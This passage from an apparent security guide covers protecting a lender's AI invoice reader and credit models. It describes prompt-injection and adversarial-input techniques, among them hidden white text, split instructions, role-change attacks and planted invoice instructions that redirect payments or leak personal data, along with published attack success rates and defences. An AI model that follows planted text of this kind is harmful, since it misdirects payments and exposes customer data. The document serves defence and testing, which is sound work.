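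A private server still needs patches because the payment application sends it text from outsiders' invoices, and an attacker could use a malicious invoice to exploit a flaw in how the server handles text. The lender can install a fix for a serious flaw the same day, as it can with its software packages. It builds a new server, tests it with the 200 made-up invoices, switches over and deletes the old server so that nobody restarts it by mistake.

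### Tests for an auditor

The auditor should run these tests with made-up data and agree in advance on a time for any that could interrupt payments.

| Test | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| Search the code, settings and logs for permanent keys, including `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` | There are none, and the provider refuses to create a new one |
| Copy a temporary token and use it after it expires | The endpoint rejects it |
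| Use the developers' credential to request another model, a tool or a stored invoice | The endpoint refuses all three, and the log records each attempt |
| Call the payment endpoint with a valid credential from outside the lender's network | The connection fails |
| Use up the developers' daily budget | Their requests stop, someone receives an alert and the invoice reader keeps working |
| Send 25,000 output tokens' worth of requests in a minute as the invoice reader | The endpoint delays or refuses the excess |
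| Have department A send a new 2,000-token text, department B send the same text, and A repeat it | Only A's second request reports cached tokens |
| Ask a shared search tool for a document that belongs to another customer | The search returns nothing from that customer |
| Compare a day's requests with the number of invoices received | The lender can explain any difference |
| Send 1,000 slightly different applications to the credit model from several test accounts | The limits apply to the accounts together, and someone receives an alert |
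| Scan the lender's public addresses for model servers, including port 11434, which Ollama uses | None answers |
| Connect to the model server without a certificate, then try to get around the proxy | Both attempts fail |
| Compare the server's version with the latest security advisories | It has every serious fix, or a named person has approved a short delay |

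## Validating what goes into the model

A request can come from the right application with a valid credential and still contain a bad invoice, so the lender checks each invoice before any model receives it. Most of these checks predate language models and cost almost nothing to run.

### Ordinary checks on one invoice

Ashdown Cleaning's PDF for $4,850 might go through the following rules.

| Check | The lender's rule | Ashdown's invoice |
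|---|---|---|
| File type | The first bytes identify a PDF, and it contains no scripts or embedded files | Passes |
| Length | At most 10 MB, 20 pages and 10,000 characters of text | Two pages, 1,900 characters |
| Encoding | No invisible characters, and no words that mix alphabets | Passes |
| Currency | One currency, the same as in the contract | US dollars |
| Amount | A positive number below $50,000 that equals the sum of the lines | $3,900 + $950 = $4,850 |
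| Date | A real date in the past 90 days, read in the supplier's usual format | Ashdown writes the month first, so 11/03 is 3 November |
| Duplicates | No earlier invoice from this supplier with the same number, or with the same amount and date | None found |
| Personal data | Nothing the task doesn't need | The software removes page two, a timesheet that names four cleaners |

The encoding rule exists because text that looks identical on screen can contain different characters. Zeng and colleagues list attacks that use zero-width characters, which take up no space, and letters from other alphabets that resemble Latin ones. A reviewer sees an ordinary word while the model receives different tokens. The rule would still accept a supplier name written entirely in Greek, because none of its words mixes alphabets.

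White text on a white page consists of normal characters, so it needs another check. The software turns each page into an image, reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and compares the result with the text it extracted from the file. For Ashdown's invoice, extraction finds 212 words and OCR finds 209, because OCR missed part of the logo. If extraction had found 260, about 50 of them would have been invisible to a human reader, and the lender would have held the invoice. The lender could also send the model only the OCR text, so invisible words never reach it. But OCR sometimes reads an 8 as a 3, which could change an amount on the invoice.

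The amount is hard to check at this stage because the software hasn't identified which number on the page is the total. It can look for a figure beside the word "total" and postpone the check when it doesn't recognise the layout. Electronic invoices with labelled fields avoid this problem, so the lender could ask its largest suppliers to send them.

A second scan of the same invoice has a different hash, so the software checks for duplicates by comparing invoice numbers, treating the letter O and the digit 0 as the same character.

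The software can replace the bank account number with a placeholder such as ACCOUNT-1 and restore the digits when the answer comes back. The provider then never receives the number. The software will sometimes mistake a long invoice reference for an account number, so the lender should test this on old invoices first.

An invoice that fails a check should go to a person. If 3% of the lender's 2,000 monthly invoices fail and each takes six minutes, staff spend six hours a month on them.

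### Unusual and altered inputs to fraud and credit models

A conventional credit model receives a row of numbers instead of a document, so rules can check much more of its input. The lender should record the range of each input in the training data and hold any application with a value outside that range. Suppose a simple linear model lowers an applicant's log-odds of default by 0.1 for every extra $10,000 of income. Typing $600,000 instead of $60,000 would divide the predicted odds of default by more than 200, which could outweigh several missed payments. A decision tree, by contrast, would treat incomes of $200,000 and $20 million the same if its highest income threshold were $180,000.

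Combinations need rules too. An applicant can be 19, and an applicant can have 15 years with one employer, but not both.

An attacker will stay inside all these ranges. Suppose the lender rejects applicants whose estimated chance of default is 10% or more, and the model gives one applicant 10.6%. The applicant might bring the estimate down to 9.8% by stating a believable income of $43,000 instead of $41,000 and a slightly lower, equally believable rent.

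Attackers can find such changes systematically. With access to a model's internal calculations, they can work out which direction to move each input to change the score most. The fastest method takes one step in that direction. A slower one takes many small steps, adjusting the figures after each to keep them within set limits, such as keeping a company's accounts in balance. Zeng and colleagues describe work in which adjusted company accounts changed a model's prediction and still looked plausible, so a rule that the totals must agree would not have caught them. Attackers without access can test changes on an approximate copy, since changes that work on one model often work on a similar one.

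The lender can measure its own exposure by taking 1,000 rejected applications, raising the stated income by 5% and counting how many the model now approves. If it approves 38, those applications were probably close to the approval threshold, and the lender can ask applicants near it for payslips. If changing the stated purpose of the loan turns 200 rejections into approvals, the model relies heavily on an answer any applicant can easily change. The lender should then retrain the model with less weight on that answer, or without it. Zeng and colleagues caution that researchers have tested many defences only on simplified benchmarks, so a test on the lender's own applications is better evidence than a vendor's general claim of robustness.

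### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Free text is harder to protect because any sentence might act as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer typing into the lender's chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in material, such as an invoice, that the system reads for someone else. An indirect attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 notes that one email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it.

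Unlike a parameterised query, a filter in front of a language model has to classify text by its content, and the content may not show whether the text is safe. A genuine letter from Ashdown and a forged one can announce a new bank account in exactly the same words.

David C prefers to compare prompt injection with the "confused deputy", an older flaw in which someone with few rights tricks a program with more rights into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". If a firm can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. He also fears that prompt injection could follow the same course as SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases that few had protected.

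Direct attacks on customer service often aim at money. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 scripts in which customers try to talk an agent into refunds or other concessions, and tested them on five models, since replaced by newer ones. Airline support was the easiest of ten kinds of service to exploit. The most consistently effective technique was to split an instruction into parts that each looked innocent and have the model combine them. A filter that checks each part separately would probably miss this.

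In a chat, attackers can also respond to the model's answers. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports tests of 15 models. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 3.6% against Claude Opus 4.6, while attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 24.7% and 16.2% of the time, respectively. Cisco sells AI security products, tested the models without a customer's own safeguards, and included attempts to obtain hate speech as well as attacks closer to a bank's concerns. But the gap is large enough that the lender should test its customer chat with whole conversations. An invoice is a single message, although its sender can submit another.

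### Evidence from simulated banks and insurers

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in 31 simulated financial workflows, including loan approval, insurance claims and cross-border payments. In each workflow, the agent could change a database, so the researchers could see what an attack had actually done. They planted 107 weaknesses modelled on real regulatory cases and attacked each with eight techniques, making 856 attacks. They also sent 107 harmless requests.

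| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses that at least one technique exploited | Success in payment and settlement tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% | 8.9% |

All these models predate 2026, so the percentages are out of date. The difference between the first two columns still matters, because a real attacker who fails with one technique will try another. Insurance tasks were the most vulnerable for several models, probably because claims handling allows for exceptions and urgent cases, while many credit decisions follow numerical limits. Pretending to give the model a new role worked better on Qwen3-Max (64.5%) than disguising the text in a code (41.1%). A filter that looks for strange characters would therefore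 miss the more effective technique.

The attacks in *FinVault* came from the agent's own user, so they apply more to the lender's customer chat than to its invoice reader. AgentDojo, a 2024 test suite, covers indirect attacks, in which the hostile text is in the material the agent reads. Its banking part has 11 tools, 16 ordinary tasks and nine attacker's goals. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) used it in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* to study whether an attacker could make the agent email out personal details it had seen while working.

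Most of the six models tested leaked something in about 20% of cases, and Llama 4 in 40%. When the attacker requested only a password in the planted text, every model except Llama 4 refused every time. When the attacker requested other details, such as a balance and an address, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 93% of cases. The models had apparently learned to protect passwords, but a bank also has to protect balances and addresses. Some models were also more likely to reveal a password when the attacker requested it together with two other details.

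Across a larger set of 48 tasks, attacks succeeded about 15% of the time on average. They worked best when the agent's real task was to extract data or authorise something, because the attacker's request then resembled that task. Invoice reading is a data-extraction task. These models are now old too, and Alizadeh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew a lot about the system, including the names of the customer and the model.

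### Attack rates for models released in 2026

The best recent models resist attacks much better. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents, and it turns the most successful attacks into a benchmark. The attackers' goals include stealing data and making unauthorised payments. Anthropic reported in September that a single attempt worked 0.1% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, and that at least one of 15 attempts worked 1.0% of the time. The 15-attempt figure was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer in that comparison. Most of the others fell between 24% and 53%.

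Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave 8.5% for the same number of attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested with its safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its protections specific to prompt injection, so the two results are not quite comparable. If anything, this difference makes Anthropic's lead more impressive.

Even a 1% attack success rate adds up across many attackers. If 20 attackers a year each had a 1% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 18%. Anthropic still described the risk as meaningful when it reached a rate of around 1% for browser agents with an older model.

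The kind of access a model has matters as much as the model itself. After 15 attempts, attackers' success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.0% when it used tools through ordinary programming interfaces but 4.1% when it controlled a computer through its screen. Earlier in the year, VentureBeat reports, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in one coding environment, but in a screen-based one they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. For a firm with an old accounting system, paying a developer to build a proper interface would be safer than letting a model click through the system's screens.

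Testing with a fixed set of attacks can also understate a model's vulnerability. Opus 5 scored 2.0% on an earlier version of Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added 670 attacks. In another test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models for practice, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario. Fable 5.1 had the best score on the fixed benchmark, but the trained attacker succeeded against it in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the attacker succeeded in 0.3% of attempts and at least once in seven scenarios. Anthropic notes that real attackers seldom know their target this well or get so many attempts unnoticed.

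A newer model is not always safer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards, released in June, had become less effective against prompt injection. Anthropic's system card reported the decline, but under a reassuring headline. The lender should also look up the attack success rates for its fallback model. If an outage moves the invoice reader from a model with a 1% rate to one with a 40% rate, the lender's defences weaken when its staff are busiest.

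### When almost every document is harmless

Many firms start with a detector that scans each document and flags likely attacks. Suppose a large bank receives a million documents, 100 of them malicious, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
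| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one in 106 flagged documents is an attack. Reviewing all the flagged documents at five minutes each takes 841 hours. For half of them to be attacks, the detector could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless documents.

The lender receives only 24,000 invoices a year, so the same detector would raise about 240 false alarms, which would take 20 hours to review. A small firm can reasonably send every alarm to a person. The large bank might review only the alarms on documents from new senders. If half of the 100 attacks come from 20,000 such documents, the detector flags about 47 of them along with 200 harmless documents, and almost one alarm in five is real. The bank would then need other controls for the 50 attacks from existing senders.

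Real detectors can do far worse. Yang and colleagues tested three general safety filters on their financial cases. LLaMA Guard 4 caught the most attacks (61.1%) but wrongly flagged 29.9% of harmless requests. On the bank's million documents, it would catch 61 attacks, miss 39 and flag about 299,000 harmless documents. LLaMA Guard 3 flagged a larger share of the harmless requests (43.9%) than of the attacks (37.4%), so a document it flagged would be less likely to be an attack than one picked at random. Meta built these filters to catch unsafe content in general, and the false-alarm rates are rough because the test included only 107 harmless requests. Before buying such a filter, a bank should run it on a few thousand of its own documents.

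### Filters and markings

A detector's 95% detection rate was measured on the attacks in its test, and attackers can reword theirs. If each rewording has an independent 5% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker who tries 20 has a 64% chance that at least one will succeed. An attacker who can download the same detector can test all 20 privately, so the lender sees only the one that worked.

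Some filters still stop many attacks. Anthropic's "probes" inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the coding test, they cut the trained attacker's success against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% of attempts to 2.05%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success from 31 to 18. In a browser test of the older Opus 4.8, safeguards lowered the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, VentureBeat reports. Gray Swan's attacker had practised on earlier models rather than on these probes, so an attacker who could study the probes might do better.

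Marking leaves the untrusted text in the prompt but labels it. The simplest method puts a tag before and after the invoice and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker can imitate the closing tag, so the lender should generate a random one for each request. Microsoft's version, called spotlighting in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, can also put an unusual character between all the words of the document. David C accepts that marking makes attacks harder, but an attacker needs only one wording that the model's training didn't cover.

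Alizadeh and colleagues tried four defences with GPT-4o: a detector, markers around tool results, a repeat of the user's request after every step, and a restriction to the tools the agent's task needed. Some stopped every attack in the 16 original tasks, but none prevented all leaks in the larger set. All except the detector made the agent worse at its ordinary work. The lender can measure this effect by running its 1,000 old invoices with and without the markers. If errors rise from five to nine, the markers cause about eight extra mistakes a month, which may still be acceptable.

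### Models trained to resist

Developers can also train a model to continue its task when a document contains instructions to do something else. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, an AI system that generates attacks for training other models to resist them. In one OpenAI test of indirect attacks on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. GPT-6 Astra, which had this training, resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks in OpenAI's test. That test uses the same family of attacker as the training, so Gray Swan's result (8.5% after 15 attempts) is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

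Researchers have tried more specialised training. Alizadeh and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, cite an attack success rate below 2% for StruQ, which separates instructions from data and trains the model to follow only the instruction channel. Jatmo, which trains a model for a single task, reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 87% to below 0.5%. A model trained only on invoices, for example, is less likely to follow an attacker's unrelated instructions. The lender could fine-tune an open-weight model in this way, but it would need a separate model for each task.

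Trained resistance to prompt injection barely reduces a model's usefulness to the customer and needs no new software. But the lender can't inspect this resistance, and the provider's next update may weaken it. It also isn't guaranteed to stop attacks designed for that model. Anthropic cites a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues showing that stronger, adaptive attacks get past defences against prompt injection.

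### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The remaining approach assumes that some hostile text will fool the model and limits what the model can then do. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads something from an outside party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Ashdown may ask the lender to pay an invoice but may not edit the supplier database, so a model reading Ashdown's invoice may not edit it either. A model reading a customer's chat message may look up only that customer's account.

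CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies a similar idea to agents that have to plan. Suppose a manager asks an agent to pay this month's cleaning invoice.

1. One model sees only the manager's request. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, reads the amount, looks up the supplier's account and proposes a payment.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount.
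3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before it proposes the payment, the software applies a fixed rule that an account number may come only from the supplier database.

Hidden text in the invoice never reaches the model that chose the steps, so it cannot add a step or change the destination account, however it is worded. The text could still make the second model, the one that reads the invoice, return $48,500 instead of $4,850, and only a check on the proposed payment would catch that.

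Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where information came from, and PYMNTS describes its protection as deterministic, meaning it follows fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. According to Alizadeh and colleagues' review, related tools that enforce such rules while an agent works have reduced indirect attacks to single-digit percentages with little loss of usefulness.

These restrictions are a problem for tasks in which the next step depends on a document's contents. An agent can't plan a reply to a complaint it hasn't read. The lender can let the model choose from a short menu, such as "send a copy of the statement", "ask for more details" and "pass to a person". A hostile letter may still influence the choice, but every item on the menu is something the lender would let any customer request. An assistant meant to carry out any request it receives by email would lose most of its usefulness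 under these restrictions, and it probably shouldn't read email from strangers.

The invoice reader gets most of this protection with little extra effort, because the lender's developers fixed its steps in advance and gave the model no tools. They can strengthen it by having the model read the invoice and Ashdown's contract in separate requests, then comparing the prices in ordinary code. A forged letter in the supplier's file then can't affect how the model reads the invoice. The second request adds a little to the lender's bill for the model.

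| Defence | Security gained | Usefulness lost | Against attackers who adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Anthropic's probes cut successful attempts on Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05% | False alarms, from 1% in the worked example to 29.9% for LLaMA Guard 4 | A trained attacker still succeeded in 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Marking | Attacks become harder, with no guarantee | GPT-4o did ordinary tasks less well | One wording that the model's training didn't cover is enough |
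| Trained resistance | 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra after 15 attempts | Very little | Without probes, a trained attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Separation from decisions | Untrusted text can't choose tools or payment accounts | Open-ended tasks, and developers' time | Rewording doesn't help with tools, but the text can still cause wrong values |

The lender should start with separation, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack, and choose a model with good published rates. Random tags are easy enough to add if the test on old invoices shows they do little harm. The lender should add a filter last, mainly to provide warnings. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their methods, so failed attempts can reveal them early. If three invoices with hidden text arrive from one sender in a week, the lender should phone the supplier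 on a number it already has.

To test the whole arrangement, the lender can plant a harmless instruction in 300 made-up invoices, such as a request to add a certain word to the answer. If the word never appears, the true success rate for similar attacks is probably below 1%. The lender's staff should not write all the tests themselves, because human testers fell far behind GPT-Red. Testing with an automated attacker from a security company or an open-source project will give a higher and more realistic rate.

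## Validating what comes out before the firm acts on it

Some hostile text will get past the lender's input checks, and the model also makes mistakes when no one is attacking it, like the five invoices in 1,000 that it misread in testing. The lender's software therefore checks every answer before acting on it. Most of these checks work the same way whether an attacker or a smudged digit caused the error.

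### Treating the answer as untrusted data

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user and to validate whatever it sends to other software. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the answer, so software that runs the answer unchecked gives that person indirect access to its functions.

Suppose an invoice gives a short script as the supplier's name, and the model copies it correctly. If the lender's payment screen inserts the name into the page unchanged, the script runs in the browser of whoever opens the payment queue and could click "approve" as that user. Coralogix's *LLMs Insecure Output Handling Best Practices and Prevention* points out that the flaw is in the application's code. It gives a real example, CVE-2024-5565, in which software from Vanna.AI ran code that a model had written.

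| Where the answer goes | What a bad answer can do | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Database query | Delete records or return another customer's data | Parameterised queries and an account with few rights |
| Web page or chat window | Run a script, or load an image whose address contains private data | Display the answer as plain text and block outside images |
| Command line | Run an attacker's program | Let the model choose only from a list of fixed actions |
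| File path | Read or overwrite a file in another folder | Let the software choose file names |
| Email | Send customers a convincing phishing link | Approved templates and links |
| Payment | Pay the wrong amount or the wrong account | The checks described below |

The image attack is easy to miss because nobody has to click anything. The chat window requests the image automatically, and that request sends the data embedded in the image's address to the attacker's server. OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications now covers this case, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). But output handling fell from fifth place to tenth on the list, which Invicti attributes to other risks becoming more urgent.

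For the new list, OWASP compared a vote of practitioners with 6,639 recorded incidents. The two rankings differed most on plain wrong answers, which were near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, argues much as David C does that developers should assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and put enforceable controls around it.

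### What a schema guarantees

The lender asks for each answer in JSON, a text format with named fields. A schema lists the fields the answer must contain and the type of each, such as a number for the total. Many model services can enforce a schema with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would violate the schema.

Suppose the model is about to write the total 5760. It gives "5" a 60% chance of coming next, "4" a 15% chance and "$" a 25% chance. The schema requires a number, so the software removes "$" and scales up the other two chances until they add to 100%. This raises the chance of the correct digit, "5", to 80%, but it also raises the chance of the wrong digit, "4", to 20%.

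*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method can't make the correct answer less likely if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. The answer's new probability is its old one divided by the share of probability the software kept at each step (0.75 in the example). No share can exceed 1, so the new probability can't be lower than the old one.

The proof also assumes that the schema permits the correct answer. If the lender's schema requires a purchase order number and an invoice has none, the model has to invent one. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which tested small models, found that constraints did harm when they turned visible format failures into valid but wrong decisions. The schema should therefore accept "missing" and "unreadable" as values, and the software should hold any invoice with either value.

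Studies disagree on how constrained decoding affects accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues found that it matched or beat unconstrained output on open models when the prompt and format were the same. The gains came mostly from rules about the answer itself, such as requiring exactly four letters, which improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. Their tasks were mainly school mathematics and word puzzles with very simple schemas. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) also reports an improvement for every model tested on about 100 JSON tasks.

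In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing JSON output lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison separated the effect of enforcing JSON from the effect of asking for it, so a difference in prompts doesn't easily explain the loss. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), whose test cases included invoices, constraints raised one weak model's score from 0% to 75% but lowered the first-attempt score of the much larger Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%. The larger model recovered to 100% when it could repair its answers.

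The lender can settle the question for its own model the way it tested markers, by running its old invoices with and without enforcement. *The Constraint Tax* found that one model's accuracy also changed with the software that served it, so the lender should repeat the test if it moves its fallback model to different serving software. If enforcement reduces accuracy too much, the lender can ask for JSON in the prompt and reject any answer that doesn't fit the schema. It should check the format on arrival in either case, because a gateway could have altered the answer after the provider enforced the schema.

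A model's answer can follow the required schema and still contain wrong values. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models on extracting facts from text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.3% of the time but got only 79.8% of the values right, and only 46.9% of its answers had every value right. The scoring was strict, since "United States" counted as wrong where the expected answer was "American", and the researchers turned reasoning off or down. They also work for a company with a model in the test. Even so, a firm that checked only schema compliance would have missed almost all of these errors.

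### Checking one invoice against arithmetic and records

Calder Print, a European supplier, charges the lender $4,800 a month plus 20% tax. The tax is $960, so the total is $5,760. The table shows four wrong answers, all of which fit the schema, and the check that stops each one.

| Problem | Arithmetic | Supplier record | Purchase order | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model returns a total of 57,600 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
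| The answer contains a different bank account | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Calder's invoice arrives a second time | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The model returns 4,300 net, 860 tax and 5,160 in total | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Recomputing the total catches the first error, a misplaced decimal point, and would also catch a $576 invoice read as $5,760. The lender's $50,000 limit on invoices would stop the first error but not the $5,760 one, which is under the limit.

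The last error is harder to catch because the model misread the net amount, then calculated a tax and total to match instead of copying them. The prompt should tell the model to copy the figures and leave the sums to ordinary software. Comparing the net amount with the purchase order catches this error even if the model doesn't follow that instruction. For work billed by the hour, the order can set a price range.

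In pseudocode, the checks look like this.

```
function check(answer, supplier_id):
    decision = HOLD
    try:
        a = parse(answer, schema)
        supplier = supplier_records[supplier_id]
        order = purchase_orders[supplier_id, a.order_number]

        if  a.tax == round(a.net * supplier.tax_rate, 2)
        and a.total == a.net + a.tax
        and a.account == supplier.account
        and a.net == order.price
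        and ledger.reserve(supplier_id, a.invoice_number):
            decision = PROPOSE(supplier.account, a.total)
    on any error:
        decision = HOLD
    return decision
```

The decision starts as HOLD and changes only if every check succeeds. If the supplier database is down or the order doesn't exist, the invoice waits for a person. Code that pays unless a check fails could pay every invoice that arrived during a database outage.

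The proposal takes the account from the supplier record, but comparing it with the account in the answer is still worthwhile, because a mismatch may mean that someone forged the invoice or that Calder changed banks. In either case, the lender should phone Calder on the number it already has.

Misread account numbers will cause false alarms. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (Berghaus, Berger and colleagues, 2025) found that models did much worse on IBANs, the account numbers used in Europe and elsewhere, than on other invoice fields, often confusing zero with the letter O or U. *From Chaos to Automation* (2025) reports the same confusion and 80% accuracy on IBANs. If 500 of the lender's invoices each month had IBANs, that accuracy would mean 100 false alarms. An IBAN includes two check digits, so software can detect nearly all of these misreadings and read the number again before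 alerting anyone.

The `reserve` step writes the invoice number to the ledger and fails if the number is already there. The lender checks for duplicates before calling the model, but two copies that arrive together could both pass that check before either is recorded. Because `reserve` looks up and records the number in a single step, only one copy can succeed.

The supplier's identity comes from the open-weight matching model, so it could be wrong too. If that model confuses Calder with another supplier, the accounts won't match. But if a backdoor attached a shell company's invoice to the shell company's own record, the accounts would match, and only the missing purchase order would stop the payment. The comparison also depends on the supplier record being correct, so staff who can edit bank details should not also approve payments.

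### How many errors remain

A firm that receives 20,000 invoices a month, ten times as many as the lender, would misread 100 of them at the lender's 0.5% error rate. Checks that catch 90% of the errors would miss ten a month. If the checks also hold 1% of the 19,900 correct invoices, staff would have 289 invoices to review each month, which would take about 29 hours at six minutes each.

The 0.5% error rate is uncertain. Five errors in a test of 1,000 invoices are consistent with a true rate of about 0.2% to 1.2%, or roughly 30 to 230 errors among 20,000 invoices. Published error rates are also much higher. In tests by Berghaus and colleagues, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 96.5% of fields correctly on clean, artificial invoices, 92.7% on old scanned ones and 87.5% on scanned receipts. Each scanned invoice had seven fields. If errors fell at random, only about 59% of those invoices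 would have been completely right, and a model would need to read about 99.93% of fields correctly to misread only 0.5% of the invoices. The true share of correct invoices was probably higher than 59%, because errors tend to cluster on the worst scans. Newer models should also do better. A firm should ask whether a vendor's accuracy figure refers to fields or to whole documents.

Adding a second check that also catches 90% of errors would cut missed errors from ten a month to one if the two checks failed independently. But suppose both checks use the same extracted text, and six of the ten errors missed by the first check arose because the software dropped a page containing a credit note. That page is also missing from the second check's input, so those six errors remain, and the two checks together catch 94% of errors instead of the 99% they would catch if they failed independently.

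Berghaus and colleagues' results include an example of errors with a shared cause. When clean invoices were converted to text before the models read them, nearly all the models scored between 84% and 86%, including the strongest and the weakest. The conversion was the main source of error, and a second model reading the same text would have repeated many of the first one's mistakes. On scanned invoices, the best score was 64.0% from converted text and 92.7% from the page images. Every document in the test was an image, so the gap may be smaller for PDFs that contain their own text.

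A second check helps the firm most when it uses different information from the first, such as a purchase order entered before the invoice arrived. The firm can measure how often both checks miss the same error by putting errors into 200 old answers, running both checks on them and counting the errors that neither catches.

### A second model as judge

Firms cannot check some answers against a record, such as whether a summary of a complaint is fair. They often use a second language model to evaluate the first one's output, but the second model may make the same mistakes.

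Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges a group of *n* judges is equivalent to on tasks where a model picks the better of two responses. Their formula is *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Ten open-weight judges, made from five models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.206, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

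Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Suppose two such models are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong in about 4.8% of cases (0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92). The second model would then catch only about 40% of the first one's mistakes.

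Two models copying figures from an invoice can misread the same number in different ways, and their disagreement reveals the error. This can't happen when they choose between two responses, because if both are wrong they have chosen the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. An invoice figure can be misread in many more ways, so two models are less likely to make the same mistake by chance, but both may still misread a blurred 8 as a 3.

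Buying the judge model from another company may not do much to prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, compared with 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was much lower (0.07), but adding the small models to the vote didn't guarantee a better result. The three leading models reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, while a mixed group of 11 reached 91.5%. A different kind of judge can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested specialised scoring models and found that language models repeated nearly all of one such model's confident errors.

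A judge can still help by flagging doubtful summaries for a person to review. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring judges on a small set of trusted examples first. The lender could take 200 summaries with known faults and count how many the judge flags. If it flags 80, the lender should assume a 40% catch rate, whatever accuracy the judge's developer advertises. The judge also shouldn't be the only check before a payment, because text that misleads the first model may mislead the judge too.

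### Text for customers and analysts

A fluent paragraph is harder to check than an invoice, so the lender should have ordinary software write as much of it as possible. In a chat reply about a loan, the model can write "Your balance is [BALANCE]", and the software fills in the figure from the customer's account, so the model can't misquote it.

An analyst's summary contains figures from many documents. The lender can require the model to return each figure with the document, page and row label it came from. Suppose a summary of a borrower's accounts says revenue rose 12% to $5.6 million. The software finds $5.6 million beside "Revenue 2025" and $5.0 million beside "Revenue 2024", then calculates the 12% itself. It checks the labels because a model can copy a real number from the wrong year. If the software can't find a figure, it removes the sentence or marks it for the analyst.

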